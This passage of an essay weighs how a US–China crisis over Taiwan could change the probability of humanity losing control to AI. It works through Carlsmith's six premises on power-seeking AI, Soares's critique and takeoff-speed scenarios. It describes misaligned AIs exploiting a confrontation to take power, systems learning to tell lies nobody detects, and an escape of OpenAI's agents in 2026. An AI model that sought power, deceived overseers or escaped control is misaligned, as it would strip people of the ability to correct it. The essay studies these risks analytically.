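The chain also leaves out other routes to a handover. In several of the stories the AIs are loyal or merely faulty, so the fourth link, in which misaligned AIs exploit the confrontation, isn't required. If the remaining five links each have a probability of 70 percent, together they give 17 percent instead of 12. The production web could lead to a handover without a crisis, which adds to the total probability.

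### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made a much-discussed estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do. Each figure in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The right-hand column is a guess at the effect a US–China crisis might have.

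| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Possible effect of a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | Less likely if war cuts off chips |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | More likely |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | More likely if secrecy hampers research |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | More likely if they get more authority |
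| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | More likely if governments won't cooperate |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. He considered the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises was false, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident.

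None of the premises is about a war, but a crisis could affect most of them at once. If it made each of the middle four a tenth more likely (80 percent becoming 88, for example, and 40 becoming 44), the total probability would rise from 5.1 to 7.5 percent. A long enough delay in building such systems could cancel that increase.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate came mostly from the number of premises. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about a half, so *n* steps push any estimate towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

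Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. Soares put the same three at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which makes 77 percent. When he tried all six premises, he got 69 percent, so his estimate also fell as the number of steps rose. But the number of steps is far from enough to explain the gap between 5 and 77 percent. They mainly disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a misaligned system in time.

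Soares proposed checking such estimates by also listing what would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplying those probabilities. If survival needed twenty years of preparation, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community, with chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival would be only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. He added that some claims, such as that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, really do need many things to happen.

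He advises looking for a factor that drives several steps and making it a premise. In the 2016 primaries, that factor might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. In a US–China crisis, an obvious candidate is whether leaders fear the rival more than they fear AI. This attitude helps explain why leaders in *AI 2027* overrule the memo, deploy Agent-5 so widely and hand it the special economic zones. A good estimate of how common the attitude is among people likely to hold office might be more useful than separate guesses about each decision.

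### What the crisis adds

Even a perfect estimate for the chain wouldn't show how much difference a crisis makes, because people might lose control of AI without one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a crisis, and that the chance of losing control is 20 percent with a crisis and 12 percent without. The total is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 12% = 14.4%

If a crisis were impossible, the risk of losing control would be 12 percent, so the possibility of a crisis adds 2.4 percentage points. That is much less than the 6 percent chance that a crisis and a loss of control both happen, because in more than half of those cases people would have lost control anyway, and the crisis would only have changed how.

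A crisis can also make a handover less likely, because a war could derail AI development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get a 0.4 percent chance that AI would do nearly all human work as cheaply as people do by 2043. Progress since then has made that figure look much too low, and they admitted at the time that multiplying ten probabilities was "almost fated to produce low odds". But one of the ten steps was avoiding a war that would derail AI, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and they put the chance of such a war at 30 percent. They expected war to become more likely as powerful AI approached, since a country such as Russia might go to war if it thought its exports and military strength were about to become worthless.

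In the invented example, if war slowed AI so much that the chance of losing control in a crisis was only 8 percent, the total chance would fall to 10.8 percent, 1.2 points lower than if there were no crisis.

| Type of crisis | Chance of losing control in it | Total risk | Effect of the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightens leaders, spares the chip factories | 20% | 14.4% | +2.4 points |
| Destroys the chip factories | 8% | 10.8% | −1.2 points |
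| Equal chance of either | 14% | 12.6% | +0.6 points |

In the last row, two large effects can nearly cancel out. A standoff that left the factories alone would still be dangerous, even if the average effect of a crisis were close to zero.

The reduction may also be temporary. If a war delayed AI by five years, the risk before 2035 might fall while the risk before 2045 stayed the same, or even rose if the war disrupted safety research. However, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the two countries might sabotage each other enough to delay advanced AI for a long time.

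Comparing futures with and without a crisis can also overstate the crisis's effect, because crises are more likely when the AI race is already intense. If the futures that contain a crisis would have had a 16 percent chance of losing control even without it, the crisis raises their risk by only 4 points, to 20 percent. It then adds 1.2 points to the overall risk instead of 2.4, and the intense race accounts for the other 1.2.

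### How takeoff speed changes the answer

In a fast takeoff, a crisis matters only if it happens within a few months. At the yearly rate implied by the blockade forecasts, the chance of a crisis is about 6 percent over six months and 74 percent over ten years. If each year is independent, the chance of at least two such crises over ten years is 36 percent.

Suppose the chance of losing control in a fast takeoff is 30 percent without a crisis and 40 percent with one, and in a slow takeoff 10 percent and 15 percent. The possibility of a crisis then adds only 0.6 points to the risk in a fast takeoff, but 3.7 points in a slow one. The total risk is still more than twice as high in a fast takeoff, at about 31 percent compared with 14 percent. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may therefore worry less about a crisis over Taiwan, even though they worry much more about AI overall.

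This assumes that the takeoff doesn't cause the crisis, which is doubtful. In a fast takeoff, as Carlsmith points out, a lead of a few weeks or months can mean a very large lead in capability. A government that saw its rival pulling away might feel it had to act at once, as Rendall and colleagues fear. If this raised the chance of a crisis to 5 percent a month, the chance over six months would be 26 percent, and the crisis would add 2.6 percentage points instead of 0.6.

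In a slow takeoff, a lot depends on what governments do between crises. Suppose each crisis moves 20 of every 100 important decisions to AI. If officials take none of them back, AI makes 60 of the decisions after the third crisis. If they take back 15 each time, AI makes 30 at the height of the third crisis and 15 afterwards. American presidents kept emergency powers for decades after the Iran hostage crisis, which is a reason to doubt that officials would take back so many.

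A slow takeoff also leaves time to learn from "warning shots", Carlsmith's term for early failures by weaker systems that people can still correct. He doubts this would be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies nobody will detect, and more capable systems may cause fewer visible failures because they are better at predicting what people will notice. Some developers would also continue despite knowing the danger. He compares this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments still haven't solved the problem.

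Soares is more pessimistic and expects people to waste any warning they get. Carlsmith replied that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would probably lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. He pointed to the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl. The events of 2026 fall between these views, since the escape of OpenAI's agents led to a two-week pause in some of the company's most advanced training. In a fast takeoff, even a response that quick could come too late.

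### Why one group refused to multiply

Kempkey and colleagues faced a similar problem in their August 2026 study of smaller wars. Besides the formula for a small war that grows into a great-power war, they wrote one for the broader damage that small wars do:

instability from small wars × usual rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

For terrorism, they wrote a formula that multiplied the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of attacks, but again didn't calculate a total. For loss of control, they didn't write a formula because they thought rough numbers would give "false precision".

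The historical record helps explain the difference. Kempkey and colleagues cite a database of 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. They report that between 1977 and 1985 the North American air defence command held over 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks, of which 1,152, or less than 6 percent, went on to a second stage. Such counts give forecasters a starting point for estimating how likely a nuclear war is, though they don't settle the question. Nobody has a comparable record of wars in which armed forces gave authority to highly capable AI.

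Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for some links, since war could make commanders either hastier or more cautious about using AI. The causes also overlap. If cheap AI spreads to more armed groups, for example, it raises the risk of both terrorism and escalation, so adding the two risks could count the same cause twice. But the sum could also be too low if the dangers reinforce each other.

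Kempkey and colleagues asked whether each route to a loss of control was plausible, how bad the result would be, and whether small wars added to the danger already posed by great-power conflict. They were right not to combine their answers into an overall probability. Invented numbers can still help identify which facts would matter most, such as whether the chip factories survive, but they can't establish whether a real crisis would raise or lower the risk.

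Researchers could narrow some of this uncertainty before a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues want them to find out whether making military AI safer makes it slower or less capable, and whether commanders at war would accept a less predictable system in return for speed.
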